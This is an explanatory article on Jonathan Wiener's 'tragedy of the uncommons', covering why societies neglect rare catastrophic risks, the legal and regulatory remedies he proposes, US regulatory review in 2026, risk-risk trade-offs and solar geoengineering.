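# Jonathan Wiener's legal and policy remedies for rare catastrophic risks

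## Why rare catastrophes are neglected

Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law, environmental policy and public policy at Duke University, uses the phrase "the tragedy of the uncommons" for a failure of government in which societies prepare badly for uncommons risks. These are catastrophic risks so rare that nobody alive has experience of them to learn from, such as the collision of a large asteroid with the Earth. Many are also existential risks, meaning that they could end human life or civilization. Wiener's proposed legal and policy remedies depend on his account of why people neglect these risks.

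The central statement of that account is a short article in *Global Policy*, *The tragedy of the uncommons*. In it, Wiener (2016) traced the neglect to habits of mind and political forces, then asked what would justify acting against a disaster that has never happened. The article appeared in a special issue on why societies ignore looming disasters, which grew out of a conference in Berlin in October 2014, according to Global Policy's *Special Issue* page. The issue also included articles by Scott Barrett on when countries manage to cooperate against catastrophe and by Susan Rose-Ackerman on the limits of cost-benefit analysis when disasters loom.

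Wiener came to the subject through practical work on regulation. His curriculum vitae (2026) lists three White House posts in 1992 and 1993, including senior staff economist and attorney at the Council of Economic Advisers. There he helped draft Executive Order 12,866, the 1993 order on White House review of federal regulations. In 1995 he and the risk analyst John Graham published *Risk vs. Risk*, a book about regulators who focus on one danger and overlook others that their own measures create. He was president of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, in 2008. His remedies rely heavily on the kind of analysis that the executive order requires of agencies, and he does not campaign against technology or oppose regulation in general.

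### Commons and uncommons

Wiener's phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" plays on the "tragedy of the commons", which the biologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. A crew that takes one more ton of fish from a shared sea keeps the whole catch, while all the crews share the loss to the stock. Each crew therefore has reason to keep fishing, and together they can empty the sea. Air pollution has the same structure.

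Wiener thinks this tragedy is real but often curable. He made the case in the *Book Reviews* of the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* (Wiener 2005), where he reviewed *Collapse* by the biologist Jared Diamond and *Catastrophe* by the judge Richard Posner. Diamond had described societies, such as Easter Island's, that apparently wore out their resources and fell apart. Wiener objected that Diamond had mostly picked failures, which cannot show what conditions separate the societies that collapse from those that cope. Many societies cope because, as a resource runs short, its price rises or neighbours notice and start to watch each other, and markets, norms or laws rein in the overuse. Wiener pointed to the US Clean Air Act and to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out the chemicals known as CFCs. Both protect something that nobody owns, which a pessimist about collective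 action would not have predicted.

These cures are possible because damage to a commons usually builds up visibly over years, so a society can try a rule, watch it fail and try a better one.

Posner's catastrophes give no such signal. He set the bar very high: even the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions, did not count as a true catastrophe in his sense, because it did not threaten the survival of the species. He gave particular attention to four dangers:

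- a large asteroid collision
- abrupt climate change, as distinct from gradual warming
- an attack with an engineered pathogen against which there is no defence
- an accident in a particle accelerator that creates a "strangelet", a cluster of quarks that would convert the whole Earth into a small lump

In his review, Wiener already calls these dangers the "tragedy of the uncommons". The events are sudden and annihilating, and leave little or no chance to respond. Geologists can find at least indirect evidence about some of them by studying past impacts and climate shifts, but there is nothing to study for the strangelet.

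Three years later, Wiener presented the idea at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford. His summary in the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) adds that as societies get better at solving commons problems, uncommons risks make up more of the problems that remain. Another speaker, the economist Robin Hanson, gave a reason to think that the remaining risk is not small. The severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, a statistical pattern in which extreme events are rare but not vanishingly so. For some kinds, including wars and earthquakes, Hanson wrote that most of the expected harm lies in events extreme enough to kill most people on Earth. If that is right, a society that learns only from such disasters as it has survived misses most of the expected harm from them. However, the inference depends on extending the power law well beyond recorded cases, especially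 for earthquakes.

Commons and uncommons problems differ in how much people can learn from experience, and size matters only because it affects that learning. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, says that societies can still handle a regional or local catastrophe by combining prevention with lessons from the last one. Oil spills and reactor accidents, for example, are terrible but provide such lessons. Some cases are harder to classify. People have plenty of experience of pandemics and wars, but none of one that ends civilization, and it is an open question how much they can learn about the larger event from the smaller ones. A single problem can also be of both kinds. If many states and companies bring samples home from other planets, each has an incentive to skimp on sterilization and put everyone else at risk, which is a commons problem. The worst outcome, an alien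 microbe loose on Earth, is an uncommons problem because it has no precedent.

The 2016 article's main thesis rests on the same distinction. Wiener argues that the best case for anticipatory precaution, which means action against a risk before it has caused the harm in question, is an uncommons risk, because the first error may leave no chance to try again. Debates about precaution usually focus on uncertainty and whether a government should act before the science is settled, but a government can be very unsure about a recurring danger and still do tolerably well by trial and error.

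### Three causes of neglect

A danger that allows no second try ought to get more attention than others. Wiener attributes people's failure to act to three causes in particular.

He calls the first the unavailability heuristic, meaning that people neglect a risk because no example of it comes to mind. The term reverses what psychologists call the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily one can recall an instance. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Availability*, describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues that asked people to compare causes of death. The subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. A likely reason is that people talk about murders more than suicides,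 so murders are easier to recall.

Wiener extends this shortcut to events that nobody can recall. If people judge probability by what they can recall, they will give such events a probability of roughly zero. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, came about 66 million years ago and left no witnesses. Even Diamond, in a whole book about collapse, assumed that an asteroid collision was "beyond our control". However, Lichtenstein's experiment does not show how people treat a danger with no instances at all, because the subjects had heard of every cause of death on the list and misjudged the proportions. Hollywood has also supplied many images of asteroids. Wiener noted this in 2005 but thought that the films made the danger look silly to the public, so the examples that matter seem to be the ones people believe in.

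Mass numbing is the weakening of concern as the number of possible victims grows. The psychologists whom Wiener cites found that people sympathize with individuals, rather than feeling more sympathy as the death toll rises. One of the studies, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic in 2007, examined how people donate to identifiable victims and to victims presented as statistics, and how deliberate thought affects their generosity. Wiener infers from this research that public empathy tends to settle on a single identified person, so an existential risk is too massive to arouse it. Charitable giving differs from government budgeting, and the research supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of how much neglect the mechanism causes.

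The return of Apollo 11 in 1969 shows how this mechanism might affect a real decision. Public health agencies and scientists had pressed NASA to quarantine the astronauts in case they brought back microbes from the Moon, and NASA prepared isolation suits, a sealed trailer and a special laboratory where they would stay for several weeks. But the capsule landed in a rough sea and grew hot inside, so the recovery team opened the hatch to get the crew out, and cabin air escaped into the atmosphere before the quarantine had properly begun. Nearly everyone would have done the same, because three famous men in a hot capsule were much easier to care about than a tiny chance of global catastrophe. About 3.6 billion people were alive at the time. If a lunar microbe could have killed them all, even a one-in-a-billion chance of releasing it meant an expected loss of between three and four lives, about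 the same as the certain death of the whole crew. The crew were not certain to die, however, and the true chance of a lethal microbe may have been far below one in a billion.

The same gap appears in monetary form in Posner's book. To put a price on extinction, he valued each life at only $50,000, compared with the roughly $7 million the US government then used for health regulations, because he assumed people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very small risk of death. He counted the six billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another six billion in the future, for a total of $600 trillion. He meant the low figure as a floor, to show that precaution is worth its cost even at that value. Wiener reports that Posner conceded that economic theory does not support so low a figure, because the value of a life hardly changes as a small risk becomes smaller, and that the public may be wrong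 to disregard unlikely risks. At $7 million each, the people then alive would by themselves be valued at $42 quadrillion, seventy times Posner's total.

The remaining cause is underdeterrence, the failure of threatened legal penalties to restrain someone who could cause a harm too large to pay for, or one that would destroy the courts. Ordinary law relies on such threats. A factory owner who expects to pay for a spill, for example, has a reason to prevent it. In Posner's accelerator case, a laboratory whose experiment turned the Earth into a lump would owe incalculable damages but pay none, because there would be no victim left to sue, no judge to hear the case and no laboratory to collect from. Its managers can foresee this, so the threat of damages does not deter them.

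Physicists live on the Earth too, so self-preservation must give them some reason to be careful. But a person who weighs only his or her own death against the rewards of a discovery ignores several billion other deaths. Liability was meant to make that person take those deaths into account. Self-preservation also does little to restrain people in charge who sincerely believe there is no risk.

Wiener's list of causes changed between 2016 and 2020. His 2020 essay describes existential risks as too rare to learn from, too massive for empathy and too devastating to wait for. The third item replaces underdeterrence, but it is a reason to act early rather than a cause of neglect. The 2016 version is more useful for designing legal remedies because it identifies a failure of the law itself.

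### Experts and the public

If memory and sympathy drive public concern, people who estimate risks by other means should have different worries. Wiener claims that experts worry more than the public does about uncommons risks. This reverses the usual account, in which a vivid event, such as a plane crash or a poisoning, alarms the public and specialists reply that the risk is small. Scholars who think that regulators react too often to headlines like to cite the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples.

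Asteroids again offer some evidence of this neglect. According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference abstracts, David Morrison told the Oxford conference that astronomers had already found and catalogued more than 80% of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids, but that no global organization had taken responsibility for planning what to do about one on a collision course. The neglect has exceptions, however, since governments have paid for asteroid defence without a disaster to prompt them. In 2022, NASA struck an asteroid with a spacecraft to test whether the impact could change the asteroid's course.

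One or two examples cannot establish the general pattern Wiener claims. His own 2005 review complicates the claim by mentioning research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others, which found that people sometimes do the opposite of what Posner supposed, dismissing routine risks and overstating rare, dreaded ones. The two patterns could both hold if people overstate rare risks when they remember an instance, as with terrorism, and neglect those with no remembered instance. In that case, rarity alone would not predict which risks people neglect.

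A less flattering explanation of the gap is that the public has learned to discount predictions of catastrophe. Wiener recalls the "limits to growth" writers of the 1970s, who forecast collapse and underestimated the power of prices and institutions to prevent it. The Oxford anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that modern warnings of catastrophe, though scientific, keep the moral structure of older prophecies, with a call to reform before it is too late. People who have seen several such predictions fail are reasonable to ask for more evidence. Wiener responded in 2005 that Posner and Diamond were sober scholars who had made it more respectable to discuss disaster. But respectability helps only if listeners can tell careful warnings from careless ones, and with an uncommons risk they have no track record to judge by.

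### From causes to remedies

The remedy depends on the cause of neglect. More public information will not do much against the unavailability heuristic if people lack a remembered case. Foresight has to substitute for experience and prompt action before the first disaster, without a wave of public demand. Mass numbing requires procedures that count expected deaths, so that officials can give a billion lives their due weight without having to feel a billion times more concern. The same count can include the new dangers that a badly aimed precaution would create. Underdeterrence requires legal controls that bind people before a catastrophe, while the courts are still functioning, because heavier penalties afterward won't deter people who don't expect to face them.

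## Acting before the first disaster: precaution, law and institutions

Most statements of the precautionary principle are about uncertainty. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Wiener's best case for anticipatory precaution rests instead on the inability to learn from experience. The two grounds often overlap, but either can exist without the other.

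The effects of a new food additive may be very uncertain, but a regulator can approve it, watch for illness and withdraw it. The first illnesses do real harm, but they also provide information. Astronomers, by contrast, know roughly how often large asteroids strike, so there is little doubt that the danger is real, but no society can learn to handle an impact by trial and error. A principle that depends on uncertainty gives no special reason to focus on asteroids, whereas Wiener's argument applies to them fully.

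Delay usually provides information, but with an uncommons risk it provides very little. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The chance that a century passes without it is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 99%. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, that chance would be 99.99%. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely should, after a quiet century, raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 50.2%. Even at the higher risk, it would take about 6,900 years, longer than written history, to have an even chance of seeing the event at least once. For a risk of human extinction, the historical record is even less informative, because anyone alive to consult it will find no extinction, however large the risk has been.

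People can learn about rare catastrophic risks without first suffering a disaster, for example by dating craters or testing a pathogen's relatives in a laboratory, and this research is itself a form of precaution. A government still needs some estimate of probability and cost to decide how much to spend, because people have no experience of imaginary dangers or of real ones that haven't happened yet.

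Governments also have to act without visible results. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, imagine security measures that cut the chance of another attack like that of 11 September 2001 from 10% to 5% over a decade. That would be a major achievement, but nobody could observe it. Politicians therefore have little to gain from preventing a disaster that would probably not have happened while they were in office.

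### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterward

A lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and for the largest harms the prospect of one deters too little. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth ten times its cost to society, but the firm would be spending $1 billion to save at most $10 million. Heavier damages would not help, since the firm already stands to lose everything, and if the disaster would also destroy the courts, the firm would expect no liability at all. Making the safeguard a condition of the firm's licence avoids the problem, because the requirement applies while the firm still has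 something to lose.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser nevertheless want to control these risks mainly through liability rather than safety regulation. They think regulators are underpaid, open to political pressure and less well informed than the firms they oversee. They would make one lead firm strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, and abolish caps on damages. The firm would have to prove it could pay for most accidents. For deepwater drilling they suggest about $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The law at the time capped liability for most oil spills at $75 million.

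A tax would then cover the expected harm beyond the firm's resources. In the example above, the tax would be $9.99 billion, and the firm would buy the safeguard if doing so removed the tax.

This repairs the incentive, but mostly through the tax, which the firm pays before any harm occurs. Setting the tax requires an estimate of the risk, and regulators may lack the knowledge to make one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest an auction in which other companies bid to take on, say, 5% of the excess damages. Multiplying the lowest bid by twenty then gives a price for the whole. That might work for oil spills, but a company that took on 5% of a $10 trillion loss would be promising to pay about $500 billion. Hardly any company could pay that much, so its bid would be too low for the same reason that the original firm was too careless. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would also base the financial requirement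 on the worst accident so far, and an uncommons risk has no such accident. Direct rules therefore look better for these risks, although poorly informed regulators are a problem there too.

Lawsuits can also increase a catastrophic risk. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the *California Law Review*, draws three tests from climate cases:

- whether a regulatory scheme already addresses the risk
- whether the defendant is creating the risk or trying to reduce it
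- whether the suit targets the underlying cause

The note assesses suits that ask oil companies to pay for seawalls favorably, but not suits against the US Forest Service over prescribed burns, the controlled fires that clear away fuel. Some courts have been more willing to hold the Service liable for these burns than for its decisions while fighting a wildfire. This gives foresters a reason to put off burning, which lets fuel build up. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Studies of private landowners found that greater liability led to fewer burns and fewer escaped burns, but the note cites no such study of the Forest Service.

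For uncommons risks, the test concerning the defendant seems most important. Under international space law, a state that tried to deflect an asteroid and only partly succeeded could owe damages for the harm on Earth even if it was not at fault. This liability may discourage reckless attempts, but it may also deter careful attempts by the few governments able to make them.

Some lawsuits can work before a disaster. In the seawall cases, plaintiffs seek money for protection before most of the flooding occurs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that potential victims who hold the legal right could get an injunction against an activity whose harm the operator could never pay for. An injunction does not depend on the courts surviving a disaster. But a judge would have to weigh the probability of disaster without a track record to go on, and usually with less technical help than an agency has.

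Regulation also affects which lawsuits can proceed. A federal appeals court rejected New York City's climate suit, holding that the Clean Air Act displaced it. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, argues that the repeal removes legal protection businesses had against litigation. By the note's first test, climate suits are now more useful because less regulation substitutes for them. By the same reasoning, lawsuits have some value as a backstop for an uncommons risk that no agency regulates, even though the threat of damages is weak.

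### The institutional tools

Most of Wiener's institutional proposals date from *Risk vs. Risk*, his 1995 book with John Graham, and he restated them in the 2020 essay. Graham and Wiener argued that regulators focus on single risks because agencies are fragmented and have narrow missions and legal powers, because regulators think narrowly, and because some of the people affected have no part in the decision. They designed their proposals to address the side effects of ordinary regulation, so the proposals' value against an uncommons risk is partly inferred.

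The basic tool is an assessment of full impacts, in which an agency estimates all the important effects of a decision, including unintended ones, before making it. For an uncommons risk, this means the agency calculates the expected harm instead of relying on sympathy. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At about $9 million for each death prevented, the figure that Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, avoiding the risk is worth $72 billion. An official who would not otherwise think about the risk has to consider that estimate. However, agencies usually write assessments when they propose a rule or a project, and for many uncommons risks nobody has proposed anything. An agency that cannot estimate the probability may also leave the risk out, which affects the total in the same way as setting the probability at zero.

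An assessment is of little use if the law stops the agency from acting on it, so Graham and Wiener also wanted agencies to have legal authority to consider full impacts. Wiener cites the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act as an example. Spaceflight shows the effect of lacking such authority. NASA has detailed policies against bringing alien microbes to Earth, but it can impose them on private companies only through its contracts. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, but it concentrates on collisions and may lack the expertise to judge biological risks. A private mission that brought samples back from Mars could therefore escape adequate biological oversight by either agency. Even with broad authority, an agency may choose not to consider a remote catastrophe, and a later government can reverse the official findings on which the agency's rules depend.

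Coordination between agencies could close some of these gaps. Under the 1995 proposal, an agency would notify others when its rules affected risks in their fields. This works if the first agency notices the effect and another agency is responsible for it, but either condition can fail with an uncommons risk.

Executive review gives a central office oversight of the agencies. In the United States this is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA could send back a rule if the agency had overlooked a small chance of disaster, and it can compare risks across agencies, which no agency can do alone. But it mostly reviews what agencies send it, so it has little opportunity to act on a danger that every agency has ignored. It also answers to the president, who has the same weak incentive as other politicians to prevent unlikely disasters.

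The most promising tool for uncommons risks may be a body that did not yet exist, which Graham and Wiener called a "council of risk analysts". It would look for future dangers and settle conflicts in which one agency's protective measure increases a risk in another agency's field. Unlike OIRA's review, its work could start before an agency proposed a rule.

Wiener reports that the World Bank later cited the idea when it recommended national risk boards. These boards would assess risks systematically and coordinate public and private action, according to the Bank's *Managing risk for development* (2013). The case for a standing body, according to the text published by GSDRC, a development research service, is that it can keep a long-term focus beyond the political cycle. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported at the time that Singapore already had such a board and that Morocco,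 Jamaica and Rwanda were considering one.

Avian flu shows why an institution of this kind might help. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2014*, the H5N1 strain prompted $3.9 billion of international spending between 2005 and 2010, which helped more than 100 countries. But the financial crisis that began in 2008 and a decline in media attention made pandemic prevention a lower priority, and much of the needed investment in veterinary and public health systems remained unfunded. Interest faded quickly even though the disease was still circulating, so interest in a disaster that has never happened is unlikely to last without an institution to maintain it.

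A council could still fail. It might have no budget or power, or it might spend its time on floods and banking crises, which produce victims every year and which the World Bank's boards also have to cover. A national council would also have reason to count only its own country's share of the benefit from preventing a global catastrophe. A separate mandate for unprecedented risks would help keep the council's attention on them, but would not help with the other problems.

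The last tool is judicial review. Courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency neglected an important effect, which gives agencies a reason to take their own assessments seriously. Wiener wrote in 2020 that this kind of review was becoming more common. But courts are much better at reviewing a rule than at reviewing the lack of one, and they can also obstruct precaution. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the US Supreme Court called on agencies to quantify the health risks of toxic chemicals. This demand makes an agency more rigorous when it regulates a common chemical, but a court that applied it to precautions against an unprecedented event might strike them down for lack of data that nobody could have.

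### US regulatory review in 2026

The American version of this system is still operating. In May 2026, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) listed rules awaiting review under Executive Order 12,866. The list marks a rule as economically significant if it has an annual effect of $100 million or more, or a serious adverse effect on such things as public health. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) presents a November article that criticizes OIRA for requiring cost-benefit analysis of tax rules, so the requirement was still in force that month.

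The budget office first issued Circular A-4, its manual for regulatory analysis, in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts that the government rescinded the revision in January 2025, so the 2003 text applies again. Wiener had praised that text for requiring agencies to consider "ancillary impacts". However, two of the rescinded changes matter a great deal for uncommons risks.

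One concerns the discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future benefits. The 2023 version set a default of 2%. The 2003 version has a default of 7%, although agencies also report results at 3%. Preventing $1 trillion of harm a century from now is worth about $138 billion today at 2%, $52 billion at 3% and only $1.2 billion at 7%. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft, thought a rate of around 3% was easier to defend than the 1.7% first proposed, so one can argue for a rate below 7% without accepting the lowest one.

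The other change is in whose lives the main analysis counts. The 2023 version recommended a global point of view, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, the main analysis covers US citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so the main estimate for a threat to everyone would leave out about 96% of the expected deaths.

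Some agencies have also stopped estimating benefits they used to count. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) traces the dispute to an EPA rule of 15 January 2026 on gas turbine emissions, in which the agency moved away from its longstanding practice of comparing costs with the monetary value of better health. According to Legal Planet's *Trump versus Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the EPA will no longer try to quantify the harm from the two most serious widespread air pollutants, even though these are the best understood environmental harms. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* reports that the agency gave uncertainty as its reason.

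The EPA's refusal to quantify the benefits of cleaner air is a bad precedent for rare catastrophic risks. If uncertainty justifies leaving out those benefits, which researchers have studied in very large populations, an agency could even more easily leave out the benefit of preventing an event that nobody has seen. In Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Dan Farber argued that if the courts accept the EPA's refusal, it will be hard to defend quantifying many other regulatory benefits.

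Courts have grounds to object to the EPA's move. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes how judges have strengthened cost-benefit analysis by demanding reasoned explanations. It describes the EPA's move as a sharp break with practice under the executive order, and as hard to reconcile with decisions that require even-handed treatment of costs and benefits.

The government is removing rules on a large scale. Korte (2026), in *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, reported in July that 702 cuts were planned. At the end of November, Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, wrote that agencies still seemed to be overlooking key benefits of the regulations they were rolling back. A repeal needs an analysis as much as a new rule does, so the tools that Graham and Wiener recommended could in principle identify a repeal that increased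 a catastrophic risk, but only if the analysis includes the protection that the repeal takes away.

### Adaptive regulation and its limit

Governments handle most other risks by correcting their mistakes. Under adaptive regulation, officials plan from the start to monitor, review and revise rules as evidence arrives. In the 2020 essay, which draws on earlier work with the economist Lori Bennear, Wiener describes several ways to do this. An agency can track key variables and review a rule every five or ten years. It can compare the rule's actual effects with the forecast, or build in automatic adjustments. It can also license a new drug or vehicle for a small group first and widen access as experience accumulates. Safety boards investigate accidents so that the next rule reflects what went wrong.

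All this costs money, and frequent revision is hard on companies that have invested under the existing rules. Wiener therefore recommends adaptive regulation mainly where conditions are changing quickly or where new evidence is likely to settle an important question. A scheduled review guarantees a new decision, which may not be better than the old one. The EPA's turbine rule of January 2026 came out of a review that the Clean Air Act requires every eight years.

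Near misses allow the same kind of learning about disasters that have not happened. Suppose a laboratory leak occurs only when three barriers fail together, and each fails independently in 1 experiment out of 100. A full leak would occur about once in a million experiments, which is too rare to observe. But staff would see at least one barrier fail in about 3% of experiments, and they could use these failures to estimate and reduce the risk of a full leak.

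The estimate depends on the failures being independent. They were not independent in the Apollo 11 breach, because opening the hatch let cabin air bypass both the trailer and the laboratory. That near miss gave later mission planners useful evidence about how a quarantine fails under pressure, but none about how deadly an alien microbe would be. In general, near misses provide more evidence about how likely safeguards are to fail than about what happens when all of them fail.

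Wiener warns that learning by adaptation may itself be a risky strategy for existential risks. Adaptive regulation depends on society surviving an error, someone being able to interpret the evidence and an institution remaining to change the rule, and an existential catastrophe could make all three impossible.

Even with an existential risk, regulators can adapt to some extent by starting with strict rules and relaxing them only as evidence of safety arrives. A government could, for example, keep samples from Mars in sealed containment until tests showed they were harmless. Regulators can then learn about the hazard without first suffering the disaster, and can lift the precaution if the danger proves imaginary. But this works only if the early stages are themselves safe, so if a single escaped microbe could cause the catastrophe, the containment has to work on the first sample.

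## Keeping precaution from causing new disasters

Sealing up rocks from Mars is a fairly harmless precaution, since the most likely harm is wasted money. Other precautions could cause disasters. In the abstract of his 2016 article, Wiener argues for anticipatory precaution but warns about "misplaced priorities and potentially catastrophic risk-risk trade-offs". A risk-risk trade-off occurs when reducing one risk creates or increases another, called a countervailing risk. Wiener subtitled the article "on the politics of apocalypse", and those politics can produce overreaction as well as neglect, because people who have ignored a danger for decades may act recklessly once they start to fear it.

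### From neglect to alarm

In his 2005 review of Posner and Diamond, Wiener saw no easy way to choose among the many ways the world might end. As people consider lower probabilities, the number of catastrophes they can imagine grows without limit. If the end of all life counts as an infinite loss, even a minute chance of it has an infinite expected loss, and every such scenario would equally justify spending the whole budget. Officials could try to spend only on "real" risks and exclude scares like the Y2K computer bug, but dismissing unlikely scenarios as unreal would bring back the neglect that Posner wanted to cure.

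Posner also worried that false alarms lull the public into inattention. Diamond thought societies have to tolerate some false alarms, since a warning system that never gives one will miss some real dangers. Wiener considered the two views very similar, because both weigh the cost of acting against the expected harm. A $1 million precaution that would certainly prevent a $100 million disaster is worth taking whenever the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government would therefore be right to act on a long series of 2% warnings, even though 98% of them came to nothing. But its citizens would mostly see waste and might stop heeding the warnings.

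Alarm can also grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a chain reaction in which a fear seems more plausible the more people express it. The process is partly informational. A resident who knows little about a chemical hears two neighbours call it dangerous, reasonably takes their word for it and tells someone else. That person now has three opinions to go on, although all three may rest on one news report. The process is also reputational, because people who privately doubt the danger play along to win approval. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can deliberately start a cascade by publicizing a vivid case.

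Kuran and Sunstein credit some cascades, such as the struggle for black civil rights, with forcing debate on neglected problems. But they count the Alar scare and the reaction to chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State as costly errors.

A cascade usually starts with a striking event, so an uncommons risk is unlikely to set one off until something resembling it happens, such as a laboratory leak or a small meteor strike over a city. People who had neglected the risk may then become alarmed within weeks, and politicians will want to act against that danger. In *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025) warn that policies made in a crisis tend to have narrow targets and create further trade-offs.

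Kuran and Sunstein would insulate civil servants from mass demands and create a public database of scientific information on risks. These safeguards suit a scare about a common chemical, where experts have data that the public lacks. They are weaker for uncommons risks. People with plenty of their own information can resist a cascade, but nobody has much direct information about an unprecedented catastrophe. Specialists may therefore rely on each other's worries as neighbours do, and insulated officials would hear fewer outside doubts.

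### Confront, compare, innovate

A badly chosen precaution can kill people. Wiener gave several examples in 2005. Posner's proposed taxes on greenhouse gases might push energy producers toward nuclear fusion, which might carry its own very small risk of catastrophe. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might worsen the collision or break the asteroid into many pieces that are more likely to hit. Military action in Iraq to disarm state-backed terrorists might lead more people to become terrorists, and someone might steal biological weapons in the resulting chaos.

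The fusion example is speculative, and Wiener qualified it with a "perhaps". He argued that, to be consistent, anyone who wants governments to take small chances of catastrophe seriously cannot ignore small chances that the remedy will cause one. By 2020 he was calling these cases catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs.

Wiener's method for keeping precaution from creating new risks comes from *Risk vs. Risk*, and he restated it in a 2020 essay as three steps. Analysts first confront all the important effects of each option, including co-benefits, which are reductions in risks the policy doesn't target. To reduce total risk, they then compare the effects by probability, severity, timing, uncertainty, type of harm and who bears it. Finally, they innovate by looking for a risk-superior move, an option that reduces several risks together.

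Airbag policy went through all three steps. Airbags saved adults but killed some children in the front seat. Moving children to the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant protected both groups, so regulators did not have to choose between them.

Suppose a government faces two equally severe catastrophes, A and B. The table shows the chance, out of 10,000, that each will occur over twenty years.

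| Option | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Policy 1 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Policy 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Policy 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An agency responsible only for A would choose Policy 1, which cuts that risk by 90%. But it also quadruples B, so the total risk rises from 14 to 17. Policy 2 also involves a trade-off because it doubles B, but it lowers the total to 11, so it is worth adopting if nothing better is available. Policy 3 lowers both risks, which makes it a risk-superior move.

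Whether Policy 1 is better than doing nothing depends on how bad B is compared with A. If B were half as severe, it would be. People who disagree about severity, or about whether safety for one country can make up for danger to another, will therefore disagree about Policy 1. They can still agree that Policy 3 is better than doing nothing, because it makes neither catastrophe more likely. However, Policy 3 may cost more, or nobody may have invented it yet.

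Every side effect has side effects of its own, and an analyst could trace them forever. Wiener uses the value of information to decide when to stop, so analysts should study a further effect only if the likely improvement in the decision is worth the cost and delay. Suppose only Policy 2 is available, and someone suspects that it would create a third, equally severe risk. If the probability of that risk is at most 2 in 10,000, the total would be 13 in 10,000 at worst. The government would still adopt the policy, so studying the risk could not improve the decision.

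Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new risk is 5 in 10,000, and otherwise it is zero. In the bad case, the total risk under Policy 2 would be 16 in 10,000, and a study that revealed this would lead the government to drop the policy and avoid 2 chances in 10,000. The study's expected benefit is 10% of that, or 0.2 in 10,000. The expected benefit of Policy 2 is 2.5 in 10,000 over twenty years, so each year of waiting loses 0.125. A one-year study is therefore worth the wait, but a two-year study, which loses 0.25, is not, even if the studies are free.

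### Cooling the Earth

Wiener's most detailed recent use of the method concerns solar radiation modification (SRM), which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Wiener and colleagues compare SRM with cutting greenhouse gas emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and list good and bad effects of all three.

The best-known form of SRM would put reflective particles such as sulfates into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It could reduce deaths from heat and might work fast enough to prevent some irreversible changes, such as the loss of glaciers. But the particles could shift regional climates, cause acid deposition and slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

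Some of the countervailing risks of solar geoengineering are political. One country might act alone, or countries might fight over who sets the temperature. Governments might also relax their efforts to cut emissions, known as mitigation deterrence. If deployment stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

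Wiener and colleagues cite one numerical comparison, published in 2024 by Anthony Harding and others. In Harding's model, particles that lowered the global temperature by 1°C in 2080, from 2.5°C above preindustrial levels, would prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, while the resulting ozone loss and acid deposition would cause about 26,000. The model leaves out the political risks and several physical ones.

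Other forms of SRM have different side effects. Ships could spray sea salt to brighten clouds over one region. The salt falls out of the air quickly, so the danger of termination shock might be lower, but neighbouring countries could lose rain, and several such projects might interfere with each other. A sunshade in space, just under a million miles away, would put no particles in the stratosphere. Its high cost might discourage a country from acting alone, but countries might race to build one for the prestige. Governments might be less likely to switch off a sunshade, but it would be harder to replace if it broke.

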